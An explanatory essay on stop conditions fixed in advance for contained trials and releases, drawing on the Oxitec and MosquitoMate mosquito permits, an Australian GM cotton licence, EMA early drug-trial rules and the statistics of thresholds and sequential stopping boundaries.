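# Stop conditions fixed in advance for contained trials and releases

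## What a stop condition is

A stop condition is a rule, fixed before a trial or release begins, that requires a named party to stop it once someone makes a specified observation. Regulators write such rules into permits for genetically modified organisms, drug trial sponsors write them into protocols, and some AI companies have put similar rules into their safety policies.

For example, in a Florida trial, the company Oxitec released male mosquitoes with a gene that prevents their female offspring from surviving. Males do not bite, and with fewer females in each generation the local population shrinks. *Emerging Mosquito Control Technologies*, a public account by the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), describes the terms. Oxitec had to sample the mosquito population every week. If it found even one live modified female, it had to stop all releases, treat the area with insecticides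 against adults and larvae, and keep monitoring.

### Six elements

That rule comes apart into five elements, and a sixth that EPA's account does not mention.

| Element | What it settles | In the mosquito permit |
|---|---|---|
| Indicator | The quantity or event to watch | Surviving modified females |
| Threshold | The value of the indicator that sets off the stop | One |
| Way of observing | Who looks, where, how and how often | Weekly sampling by Oxitec |
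| Required action | What the named party must do | Cease releases, apply insecticide, keep monitoring |
| Deciding party | Who rules that the indicator has reached the threshold | Oxitec in practice, since it does the sampling |
| Restart condition | What someone must show before the activity resumes | None in EPA's account |

EPA's terms for another company's mosquitoes do fill the last row. MosquitoMate sells males infected with *Wolbachia*, a bacterium that prevents their matings with most wild females from producing offspring. The company must stop releases within 3 km of a site if 10% or more of the eggs or larvae sampled there carry its strain on two consecutive visits. That result is a sign that the strain is establishing itself in the wild. MosquitoMate may resume if it adds another mosquito-killing product, or once the share drops below 10% in later monthly checks. These terms are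 part of a full commercial registration, so a stop condition can still apply after the trial stage.

An invented permit illustrates what each element does. A company tests a fast-growing modified carp in a netted-off arm of a reservoir. Every week it fishes the water outside the barrier at ten marked points, with a mesh fine enough to catch juveniles. If it catches two modified carp within four weeks, it must stop stocking within a day and remove the fish inside the barrier. A fisheries inspector, who receives every catch record, decides whether a fish counts. Stocking may resume once the company has repaired the barrier and eight consecutive weekly surveys have found no modified carp.

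Without the indicator, the permit refers only to "a failure of confinement", and the company and the inspector can disagree about whether a torn net with no fish outside it is one. The company must stop if carp escape "in significant numbers" when the permit has no threshold, which gives a company with three escaped fish a strong incentive to call that number insignificant.

Omitting the method of observation does more damage, because nobody notices. The company can then comply by fishing once each winter with a mesh that juveniles swim through. It catches nothing, so the stop is never triggered, and the record looks the same as that of a successful trial.

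In practice, triggers often lack a required action. *The Delta Smelt Working Group and the Delta Smelt Risk Assessment Matrix* sets out month-by-month criteria for protecting a small Californian fish from the pumps that export water from its habitat. When conditions exceed the criteria, experts meet and may recommend something useful, but the trigger doesn't require anyone to slow a pump.

If the carp permit doesn't say who decides whether the stop condition has been met, the company's biologist can call the second fish a wild hybrid, the inspector can disagree, and stocking continues while they argue. If the permit has no restart condition, the company may stop on Friday and restock on Monday. Or nobody may know how a halt would end, and an inspector who believes that one ruling will end the project permanently will be very reluctant to make it.

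Drug regulators have come closest to asking for all six. The European Medicines Agency's (EMA) *Guideline on strategies to identify and mitigate risks*, which covers the first and other early trials of a drug in people, calls for unambiguous rules that stop dosing immediately. For healthy volunteers, the minimum thresholds are one serious adverse reaction, or severe but non-serious reactions in two people in the same cohort (a group that receives the drug together). The protocol must state who makes decisions and whether a stop is final or temporary. Dosing may resume without a formal protocol amendment only if a review's conclusion falls fully within conditions set beforehand. The trade outlet Pharmafile links EMA's revision of this guidance to a volunteer's death in a French trial in 2016.

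### Containment, confinement and release

The effect of a halt depends on where the organism is at the time. Contained use is work behind physical barriers meant to prevent any contact with the outside environment, as in a laboratory or a sealed greenhouse. The Convention on Biological Diversity's *Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety*, which governs the movement of living modified organisms between countries, requires only measures that "effectively limit" their contact with the outside. That wording might allow a rare escape. Under the stricter definition any escape is a failure, which makes the stop condition clearer.

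A confined trial takes place in the open, or on live systems in the case of software, with measures that limit spread in space and time. *Test and Post-Release Monitoring of Genetically Modified Organisms (GMOs)* (Brandenberg, Sensi and colleagues, 2011), a handbook from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, describes crop trials on plots of typically a hectare or less. The grower must keep the new genes from spreading by pollen or seed, keep the plants from persisting after harvest, and keep them out of food and feed. One common measure is a minimum distance from related plants. Under the handbook, isolation is breached if a related plant flowers inside that distance, whether or not any pollen has crossed. This indicator is visible before the harm occurs, while the grower can still act to prevent it.

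Release is the stage at which the general limits on contact no longer apply. Authorities can still impose particular precautions, and monitoring should continue, but a halt now only prevents further seed sales or insect releases. Whatever is already outside stays there unless someone can find and remove it. The word "release" can mislead, because Oxitec released mosquitoes in a trial that was still confined, with fixed areas, an end date and 500-metre buffers around wastewater plants and certain farms. For an AI model, the corresponding stages are roughly a test environment with no outside connection, a trial with a limited set of users on live systems, and general availability.

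### Neighbouring instruments

Permits contain several other provisions that end or prevent an activity and are easily mistaken for stop conditions.

An entry criterion is a requirement for starting a stage. For example, when EPA (2022) extended the Oxitec permit, testing in Florida and California still could not start until each state's regulator approved it. If there is no evidence either way, an unmet entry criterion keeps the activity closed, while an untriggered stop condition lets it continue. In drug trials, rules against moving to a higher dose can be both. EMA counts them as stopping rules, but they work as entry criteria for the volunteers waiting to receive that dose.

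With a discretionary suspension, a regulator halts an activity on its own judgement. Under the U.S. Code, the head of EPA may, but need not, revoke an experimental permit at any time on finding that someone is violating its terms, or that the terms are inadequate to avoid unreasonable adverse effects on the environment. A breach of isolation in a crop trial is an intermediate case, because it requires a response but not necessarily a stop. According to Brandenberg and colleagues, the grower must inform the authority and take action, which can range from destroying the trial to monitoring the field more strictly after harvest.

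An expiry date ends an activity regardless of what anyone has observed. The Florida Department of Agriculture and Consumer Services (FDACS) authorised the mosquito trial through April 30, 2024, but its *Experimental Use Permit OX5034 Aedes Aegypti* (2022) also made continued use depend on a $200 renewal fee, due by the end of January 2023. The fee requirement resembles a stop condition because a stated event, a missed payment, would have ended the trial early, but that event had nothing to do with the mosquitoes.

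Duties to report incidents are the easiest to confuse with stop conditions because they share most of the same parts. FDACS required Oxitec to notify it of any adverse effect within 24 hours, and the federal rule *Program surveillance and reporting of data* in the Code of Federal Regulations requires holders of experimental permits to report adverse effects immediately. Neither duty halts anything by itself. MosquitoMate must report to EPA within 30 days if anyone detects a female with the company's *Wolbachia* strain in the environment. That duty has an indicator, a threshold of one, a responsible party and a deadline, but a detection only triggers a report, whereas detecting a single modified female would have ended Oxitec's releases.

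### The case for fixing the condition in advance

Even if a regulator can revoke a permit whenever it sees cause, it may have reason to fix stop conditions before the trial instead of waiting to see how the trial goes. The argument for doing so depends on three premises, any of which could be false while the others are true.

The premise people cite most is that judgement becomes less impartial once money and reputation are at stake. A company two years into a trial, and an official who has defended it at public meetings, are both likely to interpret an ambiguous trap count more favourably than they would have at the outset. *Decision-making Triggers in Adaptive Management* (Nie and Schultz, 2011) offers some support. It studies US agencies whose plans for land and wildlife are supposed to change as monitoring results come in, and examines "triggers", commitments negotiated in advance about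 what an agency will do if monitoring shows a given result. Drawing on the legal scholar Holly Doremus, Nie and Schultz argue that built-in agency biases and political pressures influence which questions agencies ask and how they collect, interpret and act on information. They do not blame bad faith. Their evidence concerns institutions under pressure, not the influence of money already spent, so it only partly supports the premise.

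Drafting stop conditions early moves the dispute to an earlier stage but does not remove the pressure. Much of the controversy in the eight cases that Nie and Schultz describe was over how cautious the trigger points should be. It still helps to have the dispute early, because nobody yet knows whom the results will favour.

The next premise is that a written rule shortens the time between seeing a problem and stopping. If a volunteer in a drug trial has a serious reaction, the staff stop dosing and discuss it afterwards, because the limit on such reactions and the response to them are already settled. This holds only where the rule leaves little to interpret. EMA's version gains speed by counting any reaction "at least possibly related" to the drug, which causes some false alarms. A rule also cannot shorten the time it takes someone to notice a failure.

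Finally, outsiders can check whether a fixed rule was followed. They only have to ask whether the observation occurred and whether the named party stopped, whereas someone who objects to an official's discretion has to show that the official judged unreasonably, which is hard. Nie and Schultz report that a federal court approved a plan for salmon on the Sacramento and San Joaquin rivers because its monitoring, triggers and remedies were legally enforceable. Other triggers in their study were much looser. At the Pinedale gas field in Wyoming, a 15% decline in mule deer led only to the Bureau of Land Management choosing from a list of responses, such as buying out leases or improving habitat.

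A later journal article with the same title, *Decision-Making Triggers in Adaptive Management*, concludes that triggers make it more certain that agencies will take particular actions. The article rests on a qualitative review of law and politics, so it is better evidence for the logic of the premise than for the size of the effect. The premise also depends on access to the data, because outsiders can check very little if the permit holder collects the data and keeps them private.

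There are three objections to all this. One is that a stop condition covers only the failures its drafters foresaw. *Trigger Itch* (2010), a blog post that proposes enforceable triggers for US agencies, concedes that nobody can work out every scenario beforehand. Brandenberg and colleagues want monitoring after release to look for unanticipated effects as well as the listed ones.

Some failures may also be undetectable with the methods the permit prescribes. An escaped carp that swims through the mesh is a failure in the ordinary sense, but it will not trigger any threshold, however strict.

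Even when monitoring works, it may detect a failure too late. Nie and Schultz warn that by the time a population crosses a legal threshold, it is often already at a crisis point. EMA gives a smaller example, in which a protocol requires 48 hours of safety data before moving to the next dose level, but a volunteer falls ill on the seventh day, after the decision to raise the dose.

How serious these objections are depends on the field, the organism and how carefully the stop condition was drafted. The following sections test them, beginning with what regulators have written into release permits.

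## What release permits fix in advance

Release permits fix many terms in advance, mostly about where, when and how the organism may be released and what the permit holder must report. Terms that require someone to end the trial are rarer. The rule about a single modified female in Oxitec's Florida trial is an unusually clear example, and the rest of that permit is easier to understand with some knowledge of how the mosquito works.

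### Why the females should die

Oxitec's OX5034 mosquito is a strain of *Aedes aegypti*, the species that spreads dengue and Zika. It carries a gene for a protein, tTAV, that increases its own production. In females, the protein builds up until it kills them in the second or third larval stage, while males with the same gene develop normally. Tetracycline, a common antibiotic, switches the gene off. Oxitec gives its breeding stock tetracycline so that females survive to breed, and rears the mosquitoes for release without it so that only males emerge.

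EPA's *Response to Comments to the Notice of Receipt of an Application*, published in 2020 alongside the first permit, describes what should happen to the gene in the wild. Each released male has two copies, so all his offspring inherit one. His daughters die, but his sons survive and pass the gene to half of their own offspring, and the daughters who inherit it also die. Once releases stop, the share of males with the gene should halve in each generation if carriers mate as successfully as wild males. Ten halvings leave fewer than one male in a thousand with the gene, which fits EPA's expectation that it will disappear within ten generations.

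Because of this pattern of inheritance, Oxitec has to look for modified females that have reached adulthood, which should not exist. Modified males and young larvae are present throughout the trial area by design, so finding one does not indicate a problem.

EPA had reasonable evidence for its conclusion that the trait kills every female. When Oxitec crossed its mosquitoes with wild ones in the laboratory and withheld tetracycline, no female carrying the gene survived to adulthood. The crosses included females with a single copy of the gene, as releases would produce, and field trials abroad gave the same result. During the consultation, campaign groups had objected that Oxitec had put no survival figures in the public file. Their concern had a precedent in the company's earlier strain, OX513A. Staff separated its sexes by the size of the pupae, and up to about 5% of larvae of either sex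 survived the lethal gene.

A modified female could still survive to adulthood if her larval water contained enough tetracycline or if a mutation disabled the lethal gene. The permit uses a distance rule to limit the first risk and relies on monitoring for the second.

### Keeping the antidote at a distance

To judge the antibiotic risk, EPA compared the doses that let females survive with the concentrations researchers had measured in American waters. For every tetracycline-family drug it considered, the lowest dose that produced females able to fly was at least twice the average environmental concentration. That margin offers limited reassurance, because one pool with enough antibiotic can produce a survivor, and some pools could be well above the average.

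Based on its own survey of the literature, Oxitec made the stronger claim that nobody had ever recorded a high enough level in a place where *Aedes aegypti* might breed in the United States. Oxitec pointed out that researchers often sample sewage works, rivers and pig-manure lagoons, whereas this mosquito prefers small containers of clean, still water such as tyres and flower vases. Oxitec offered this as reassurance, but it also means that many of the measurements come from places the mosquito rarely uses.

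The 500-metre exclusion covers the remaining part of that risk near large sources. In 2020 EPA considered sewage, which can contain tetracycline that people have taken, and Florida's citrus groves, where growers spray a related drug against a bacterial disease. EPA later added apple, pear, nectarine and peach crops and commercial cattle, poultry and pig farms. It probably did so because the amended permit of 2022 had opened 29,400 acres in four Californian counties to testing, whereas EPA had not expected to find livestock near the urban sites of the first permit.

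The 500-metre buffer is based on studies in which researchers release mosquitoes and recapture them. They recover most *Aedes aegypti* within 20 to 50 metres of the release point and hardly any beyond 200 metres. The farthest recorded flight of an OX5034 male in Brazil was 198 metres, so the buffer is about two and a half times that distance.

Those figures describe how far a single mosquito flies, but the gene can spread farther over several generations. A male's sons start from wherever their mother laid her eggs, so the gene can cross 500 metres in three generations even if no carrier flies more than 200 metres, although far fewer males carry it by then. Campaigners also pointed out that dried eggs survive for months and can travel on moved containers. EPA answered that the gene would die out wherever it ended up. That is a good answer to the fear of permanent establishment, but a few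 females could still survive near a sewage works before the gene died out.

To cover this gap, Oxitec must look for modified females within 100 metres of any possible tetracycline source that lies within 1,000 metres of a release site. Suppose the company places a box of eggs 700 metres from a sewage works. The site is legal, but Oxitec must also sample at least 600 metres from the box, which is three times the longest recorded flight. If EPA's assumptions hold, it will find no modified females there. Finding one would show that the gene travels farther than the studies suggest and that the water contains enough of the drug to keep modified females alive.

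Household sources of tetracycline are harder to guard against, because no buffer can keep mosquitoes in a residential area away from houses. One commenter cited a laboratory study in which OX513A larvae survived on cat food made from chicken that contained tetracycline. EPA replied that outdoors the food would have to sit in the shade for eight to ten days, in a container with enough water for larvae, because sunlight breaks the drug down. These conditions are unlikely to be met in any one bowl, but EPA did not estimate how often they might be met across several thousand acres. Weekly sampling is the only safeguard against household sources.

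### When a female turns up

Oxitec planned its field work in two steps. In the first trial, it would release males from a single point surrounded by rings of traps to learn how far they fly. In the second, it would release them from many points and set traps at the edge of the area mapped in the first trial. All the traps are outdoors, usually near homes or businesses. Staff tell modified insects from wild ones by a red fluorescent protein, whose gene sits next to the lethal gene so that offspring inherit both together.

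If one of the insects is a modified female, Oxitec must stop all releases of OX5034. Read literally, the 2022 terms would require it to stop releases in California even if the female was caught in Florida. The duty to apply insecticide covers only the treated area where the female was found.

The insecticide may also work less well than EPA assumed. After members of the public asked for a mitigation plan, the agency required Oxitec to have one and observed that OX5034 is sensitive to chemical pesticides. But a surviving female in the field would be descended from a wild mother and could inherit her resistance. According to the Florida Keys Mosquito Control District's *Fact Sheet*, local *Aedes aegypti* have developed resistance to some existing control methods, which is one reason the district wanted Oxitec's mosquitoes. Resistance wouldn't affect the stop, but it could make the clean-up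 less effective because that depends on spraying.

It is unclear what would allow Oxitec to start again, because neither EPA's announcement of the 2022 permit nor its web page gives a restart condition. Once the experiments end, Oxitec must keep monitoring until it has found no OX5034 mosquitoes of either sex for two successive generations, which means at least ten weeks. EPA could have made the same result a suitable condition for restarting, but its public descriptions apply the standard only to closing down the trial. If Oxitec had caught a female, it would presumably have had to negotiate a restart with EPA, which could cancel the whole permit at any point in its 24 months.

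Monitoring for mutations has a similar gap. In a letter to a local group opposed to the trial, EPA (2021) explained that Oxitec had to check larvae from the field for genetic resistance to the lethal trait throughout the permit period. The group had cited a 2020 study, published after EPA approved the trial, in which some fruit flies survived a related lethal gene, and feared that Oxitec's females might survive too. EPA reviewed the study and concluded that the result didn't apply to Oxitec's insects. Oxitec had reported no resistance over the equivalent of 27 generations or in releases of more than 12 million males. But EPA didn't specify in the letter what would happen if resistance were found, or whether a resistant larva would count as a detected female. If it didn't count, releases could continue after the earliest warning sign and stop only when an adult appeared.

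Another automatic provision in the permit requires Oxitec to take its rearing and release boxes back to a secure facility if a tropical storm, a hurricane or an advancing wildfire threatens. This works like a stop condition whose indicator is an outside event. Its advantage over the rule about females is that the company can act before anything has gone wrong.

### The mosquito in 2026

No one has publicly reported a modified female from the trial. When EPA extended the permit in March 2022, it stated that field testing had detected none and that Oxitec had reported no adverse effects since releases began in April 2021. Releases in the Keys continued through the 2022 and 2023 seasons, and the permit then expired as scheduled. EPA (2026) states that, as of May 2026, nobody may release genetically engineered mosquitoes in the United States and that it knows of no releases since the permit expired.

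Oxitec has applied to EPA for a commercial registration so that it can sell the product, and EPA's statement implies that the agency had not granted one by late May. Oxitec (2026) announced in February that it would change its name to Flyttr.

The application has revived the question of who can see the trial's results. In comments opposing the registration, the campaign group Center for Food Safety (2024) and its allies complained that neither EPA nor Oxitec had released any data from the extended trial. The group had filed a freedom of information request and received nothing. Although it is a committed opponent, its complaint matters because outsiders cannot check whether Oxitec obeyed the rule without knowing how many mosquitoes it caught each week, where it caught them, and how many were modified females.

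### An Australian cotton licence

Crop trials pose a different problem, because plants stay where the grower puts them and only their pollen and seed can leave. A current licence from Australia's Office of the Gene Technology Regulator (OGTR) allows Monsanto Australia to grow cotton that tolerates herbicide and resists insects. OGTR's *Limited and controlled release of cotton genetically modified for herbicide tolerance* (2024) consists largely of precise limits. In 2024 Monsanto could plant up to ten sites of up to three hectares each, with no more than ten hectares in total. The limit on total area rises to 75 hectares from 2025 and to 100 from 2028.

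These increases depend only on the calendar. The condition that sets them doesn't require Monsanto to show that the smaller plantings stayed confined before it moves to larger ones, although the regulator can suspend or change the licence in the meantime. In a drug trial under EMA's guideline, by contrast, the sponsor has to review the results of one dose before it gives a higher one.

Monsanto can choose between two ways to restrict pollen. It may surround the crop with at least 20 metres of ordinary or already approved cotton, which must flower at the same time so that it catches the pollen. Or it may keep the first 100 metres around the crop free of cotton plants and the next 1.4 kilometres free of cotton crops.

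The second arrangement contains a real stop condition. People trained to recognise cotton must inspect the outer zone at least once every 35 days, beginning two weeks before the modified crop is expected to flower. If they find that someone has planted cotton there, Monsanto must have it destroyed before it flowers, or else destroy its own. The licence requires the company to have access to the outer zone but not to control it, so the other cotton may belong to a neighbour. If the neighbour won't destroy it, the trial at that site ends.

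This rule does well against the six elements. Any planted cotton meets the threshold, the licence specifies who inspects and how often, and the required action has a deadline that both sides can see in the field. Monsanto also may not plant modified cotton while a cotton crop stands in the outer zone, which is an entry criterion for the first planting and would serve as a restart condition for the next. The rule has two weaknesses: Monsanto's own inspectors make the finding, and the company may have little time to act on it. If the first inspection takes place two weeks before flowering and reveals a neighbour's crop, the company has only those two weeks to reach an agreement or destroy its own plants.

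This stop condition doesn't apply if Monsanto chooses the belt of ordinary cotton instead. The condition describing the belt requires it to be dense, continuous and in flower at the right time, but doesn't specify what to do if half of it fails to bloom. Monsanto would then be in breach of its licence, and the regulator would have to decide how to respond.

The contingency plan for modified cotton found outside the areas that Monsanto has to inspect must provide for notifying the regulator immediately, recovering or destroying the plants, and finding any offspring. The licence's definition of such a plan does not include a duty to stop growing the crop elsewhere. A neighbour's ordinary cotton can therefore end the trial at a site, even though modified cotton on a distant roadside does not have to. This is partly reasonable, because nearby cotton gives the genes a continuing route to spread,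 which destroying the trial crop closes, whereas spilled seed is usually a single event that people can clear up. But seed on a distant roadside may also mean that the company is handling seed poorly at every site, and no fixed rule in the plan covers that possibility.

The two cases also differ in how monitoring ends. Oxitec could know in advance what result would end its monitoring, whereas Monsanto must continue until the regulator signs off the site in writing. Until then, Monsanto must inspect the site at least every 35 days and destroy any sprouting cotton before it can flower. It must also clear the site within 28 days of harvest.

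### Limits, reports and halts

The Australian licence and the American mosquito approvals set some duties that apply to a trial automatically and leave other decisions to the regulator's discretion. MosquitoMate's commercial registrations are included for comparison with the trial permits.

| Approval | What halts activity automatically | What the holder must do or report without a halt | What the regulator decides |
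|---|---|---|---|
| Oxitec's federal permit | One modified female; an approaching storm or wildfire | Sample every week; monitor after the trial for at least 10 weeks | Whether to cancel the permit, at any time |
| Florida's permit for the same trial | No separate trigger, but the federal terms bind the company | Give 72 hours' notice of each application; report adverse effects within 24 hours | No power stated in the permit |
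| MosquitoMate's registrations | 10% of sampled eggs or larvae carrying its strain on two visits; a batch that fails quality control | Report to EPA twice a year; report any infected female within 30 days | No power stated in EPA's account |
| Monsanto's cotton licence | A cotton crop within the isolation zone, unless it is destroyed | Inspect at least every 35 days; report escapes immediately | Suspension, cancellation and final sign-off |

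Most permit terms set limits or reporting duties, and few set a trigger that halts the trial. Six of the eleven conditions in Florida's permit required Oxitec to notify the state agriculture department (FDACS) or send it a report. They covered the names of participants, the treatment sites, three days' notice of each application, any adverse effects, an interim report and a final report. None of the eleven required Oxitec to stop because of something it had seen in the field. The state did require the company to follow the federal permit, which barred releases after a modified female was caught, so such a release would have broken both permits.

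Three of the four documents contain at least one automatic halt, so the expectation holds up less well when counted by document. The halts vary greatly in speed. Oxitec samples weekly and must stop at the first female. MosquitoMate checks each site quarterly and returns a month later if the result is positive. If its strain passes 10% just after a visit, about four months can pass before it must stop releases nearby. MosquitoMate's production is more tightly controlled, because the company must halt any batch that fails the quality standards, which allow one female per 250,000 males.

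Four documents are too few to establish what most permits contain, and triggers are probably less common in permits generally than in these four. Three of them govern insects that were new, and Oxitec's were also fiercely contested. More than 31,000 people went on record against the first Oxitec permit, most of them through a petition and a mass mailing. Regulators have more reason to write an explicit halt into such a permit than into a routine one. None of the four comes from the European Union or from the US Department of Agriculture, which oversees field trials of modified crops. A proper test would count the triggers in a random sample of permits from several countries.

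Except for those triggered by storms, the automatic halts all respond to signs that the organism could spread, survive or reach the wild in the wrong form, and none responds to harm. If people near Oxitec's boxes had developed an unusual rash, the company would have had to report it within a day, and EPA would then have had to decide whether the mosquitoes were responsible and whether to act. Harm probably doesn't trigger an automatic halt for practical reasons. An inspector can check whether a mosquito is female and glows red, but linking a rash to a mosquito takes an investigation, and halting the trial at every complaint would interrupt it constantly.

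Regulators also have good reason to prefer limits to halts, because a limit works even if nobody is watching, while a halt depends on the monitoring that triggers it. The 500-metre buffer lowers the chance of a surviving female whether or not Oxitec's traps work well. The New Zealand Gazette's *Genetically Modified Organisms Trial Conditions* (1998) went further for a brassica trial that year, requiring staff to remove or destroy every plant before any flower buds opened.

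The law may also discourage detailed planning for failure. EPA can issue an experimental permit only if it finds that the trial will cause no unreasonable adverse effects, so its staff have already concluded that serious failure is improbable by the time they write the conditions. When members of the public asked for a plan in case something went wrong with OX5034, EPA replied that the chance of needing one was very low, though it did require one. Officials who have already judged failure unlikely have little reason to work out in detail what happens after it, which may be why the restart condition is the element most often missing.

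The weakness of limits is that they come from the same assessment used to declare the trial safe. EPA derived its buffer from recorded flight distances and published measurements of tetracycline. If either is wrong, the buffer is wrong too. Only a rule tied to what people find in the traps can reveal the mistake, and its usefulness depends heavily on how many finds it takes to trigger it.

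## How a threshold is chosen

Oxitec had to end its releases at the first modified female, while MosquitoMate may continue until its strain makes up 10% of the eggs or larvae sampled near a site. If a threshold is too low, chance events will end safe trials (a false stop), and if it is too high, a harmful trial can run to its end without reaching it (a missed failure). With a fixed amount of data, raising the threshold makes false stops rarer but missed failures more common.

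### False stops and missed failures

Suppose a company gives a new drug to 20 volunteers and counts severe headaches. Each volunteer has a 5% chance of a severe headache during the trial even if the drug is harmless, and a 25% chance if it is harmful. The company doesn't know whether the drug is harmful, and must decide beforehand how many headaches will end the trial.

If p is the chance of a headache for each volunteer, the chance of exactly k headaches among the 20 is C(20, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(20 − k), where C(20, k) is the number of ways to pick k people out of 20. The chance of a stop is the sum of these chances for every k at or above the threshold.

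| Headaches that end the trial | Harmless drug: chance of a false stop | Harmful drug: chance of a stop | Harmful drug: chance of a missed failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64% | 99.7% | 0.3% |
| 2 | 26% | 98% | 2% |
| 3 | 8% | 91% | 9% |
| 4 | 2% | 77% | 23% |

A company that stops at two headaches will abandon about a quarter of its harmless drugs. Waiting for a third cuts that to 8%, but 9% of harmful drugs then pass instead of 2%. Waiting also exposes more people to a harmful drug, because the second headache comes on average with the eighth volunteer and the third with the twelfth.

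The best threshold depends on how bad each error is and how often drugs are harmful. If 100 of 1,000 such trials test a harmful drug, stopping at two headaches instead of three adds about 170 false stops and prevents about 7 missed failures. That is worthwhile only if a missed failure is at least 25 times as bad as a false stop. If it is more than about 160 times as bad, the company should stop at the first headache. If it is between 4 and 25 times as bad, three is the best threshold, and below that the company should wait for at least a fourth. If half the drugs were harmful, stopping at two would be better than stopping at three once a missed failure was about 3 times as bad as a false stop. A company with worrying results from animals should therefore choose a lower threshold than one without.

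The harm from a false stop or a missed failure varies enormously between trials. A false stop for a headache pill that has many alternatives loses some money and a few months, but if the drug is the only potential treatment for a fatal disease, a false stop may lead to deaths. The harm from a missed failure may end when people stop taking the pill, whereas an organism that spreads by itself may be impossible to recall, which is a strong reason to set its threshold low.

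The 5% and 25% are choices too. A drug that gives 15% of people a severe headache would reach a threshold of three in only about 60% of trials. By designing the rule around 25%, the company has accepted, perhaps without noticing, that it would miss a 15% rate in about 40% of trials.

More data can reduce both errors at once. With 40 volunteers and a threshold of five, the false-stop rate falls to 5%, and the trial still stops for 98% of harmful drugs. But the company may expose up to 40 people to a harmful drug, and many trials cannot recruit that many.

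### Looking more than once

The percentages in the table stay correct even if staff check after every volunteer, because a count of headaches can only go up. When a trial compares two groups, however, the difference between them grows and shrinks as results come in, so each check is another chance to see it at a misleading extreme.

Statisticians usually express the strength of such a comparison as a p-value, the chance of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the two treatments work equally well. A single test at the 5% level has a false-alarm rate of 5%. *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* (Pocock, 1978) shows how this rate rises when researchers repeat the test on accumulating data. It reaches 8% with two tests, 14% with five and 19% with ten. With enough tests, a false alarm becomes certain. The rate for five tests is less than 25% because each test includes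 the data from earlier ones, so their errors overlap.

Pocock reported a survey of 40 cancer trials, in which 33 of the investigators had analysed their results before their trials ended. Of the 38 who answered a question about stopping rules, 22 had none.

According to *Trial Sequential Analysis in systematic reviews with meta-analysis*, Abraham Wald's test from the 1940s lets an experimenter continue until the data favour one of two hypotheses. It worked for quality control in wartime factories but was never widely used in medicine, possibly because a trial could go on forever if the true effect lay between the two. Pocock's method fixes the number of tests in advance and makes each one stricter, so that the false-alarm rate over the whole trial stays at 5%. With five tests, a result is significant only if its p-value is below 0.0158.

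The other well-known boundary, by O'Brien and Fleming, is extremely strict at first and then relaxes. Both boundaries set thresholds for z, the difference between the groups divided by its standard error (a measure of how much the difference varies by chance). Pocock's threshold is the same at every look. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist group-sequential clinical trial designs* gives O'Brien and Fleming's as a constant divided by the square root of the information collected so far. If information is measured as a fraction of the full data, the constant for five equally spaced looks is about 2.04, so the first threshold is 2.04 / √0.2, or about 4.56.

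| Look | Share of data | Pocock: z | Pocock: p-value | O'Brien–Fleming: z | O'Brien–Fleming: p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 2.41 | 0.016 | 4.56 | 0.000005 |
| 2 | 40% | 2.41 | 0.016 | 3.23 | 0.0013 |
| 3 | 60% | 2.41 | 0.016 | 2.63 | 0.008 |
| 4 | 80% | 2.41 | 0.016 | 2.28 | 0.023 |
| 5 | 100% | 2.41 | 0.016 | 2.04 | 0.041 |

*Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials* describes a simpler compromise, the Peto boundary, which requires a p-value below 0.001 at the first four looks and below 0.05 at the last.

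The choice of boundary can decide the result. In Pocock's example, a trial compared two drug combinations for lymphoma, a cancer of the immune system. At the fifth and last look, tumours had shrunk in 31 of 59 patients on one combination and 23 of 67 on the other, which gives a p-value of about 0.039. This was interesting but inconclusive under Pocock's boundary. The same data would have been significant under O'Brien and Fleming's boundary, which has a threshold of 0.041 at the last look.

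Course slides from the University of Washington favour strict early thresholds and more lenient late ones. One reason is that staff may not yet understand the protocol when the first results come in. Another is that Pocock's strict final threshold makes real effects harder to detect, so the trial needs more patients. The slides add that Pocock recommends against his own procedure.

Regulators who cannot visit at regular intervals can use a "spending function", a schedule for how much of the 5% false-alarm allowance they may use up by the time they have a given share of the data. *Essential statistical principles of clinical trials of pain treatments* explains that researchers who specify one can change the number and timing of their looks at the data during the trial without losing control of the false-alarm rate.

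These boundaries are mainly for deciding that a treatment works, and they can be badly wrong for deciding that it harms people. Suppose a trial has 20 treated and 20 untreated patients at the first of five looks, and none of the untreated patients has had a serious reaction. With the kind of test Pocock used, O'Brien and Fleming's boundary would not stop the trial until 14 treated patients had had a serious reaction. Pocock's boundary would stop it at six, and an uncorrected 5% test would stop it at four. The test is only approximate with so few patients, but most safety committees would want to stop before 14 patients had reacted.

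Safety rules often stop a trial on weaker evidence than efficacy rules do. If researchers wrongly conclude that a drug works, doctors may prescribe it for years to people who were never in the trial. If they wrongly conclude that it is harmful, the usual result is a delay, and a review can correct the mistake. *Group sequential analysis of marked point processes* adds the more direct reason that stopping early for adverse effects limits how many participants suffer them.

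A looser rule still causes more false stops. If a committee ran an uncorrected 5% test at each of five looks, about 14% of trials of equally safe treatments would give a false alarm, and in about half of those the new treatment would look more dangerous. That leaves about a 7% chance of wrongly abandoning a safe drug, which may be acceptable, but the committee should know the risk when it chooses the rule.

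### One event, a rate or a trend

A threshold also depends on the form of the trigger. The simplest trigger is a single event, which suits a failure that should almost never happen if the trial's assumptions are right. Oxitec's rule about the first OX5034 female fits this case. EMA's rule about one serious reaction in a healthy volunteer does too, because healthy people seldom fall seriously ill during a short trial and get no medical benefit to offset the risk. The same rule would quickly end many cancer trials, because effective cancer drugs often cause serious reactions.

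The larger the trial, the rarer the triggering event must be. If a single event stops the trial, keeping the chance of a false stop below 5% requires a background rate below about one in 400 with 20 subjects, and below about one in 20,000 with 1,000 subjects. A trigger that worked in a small trial can therefore make a large trial of the same product almost impossible to finish.

When the event has a known background level, a rate works better than a fixed count. If 5% of people get headaches anyway, about ten of 200 volunteers are likely to have one by chance, so a fixed threshold of two would end almost any trial of that size. A rate allows for the trial's size, but it needs a minimum sample. Suppose MosquitoMate's strain accounts for 5% of the eggs near a site. If staff sample 20 eggs, the sample will reach the 10% threshold 26% of the time. With 200 eggs, this would happen in well under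 1% of samples.

Requiring two positive visits in a row, as EPA does, also reduces false stops. With 20 eggs per visit, the chance of two false positives in a row is about 7%, and if the true share were 25%, about 95% of paired visits would still meet the rule. These figures assume that each egg is an independent observation. But a female may lay many eggs in the same container, so 20 eggs could come from two or three mothers and provide much less information than 20 independent observations.

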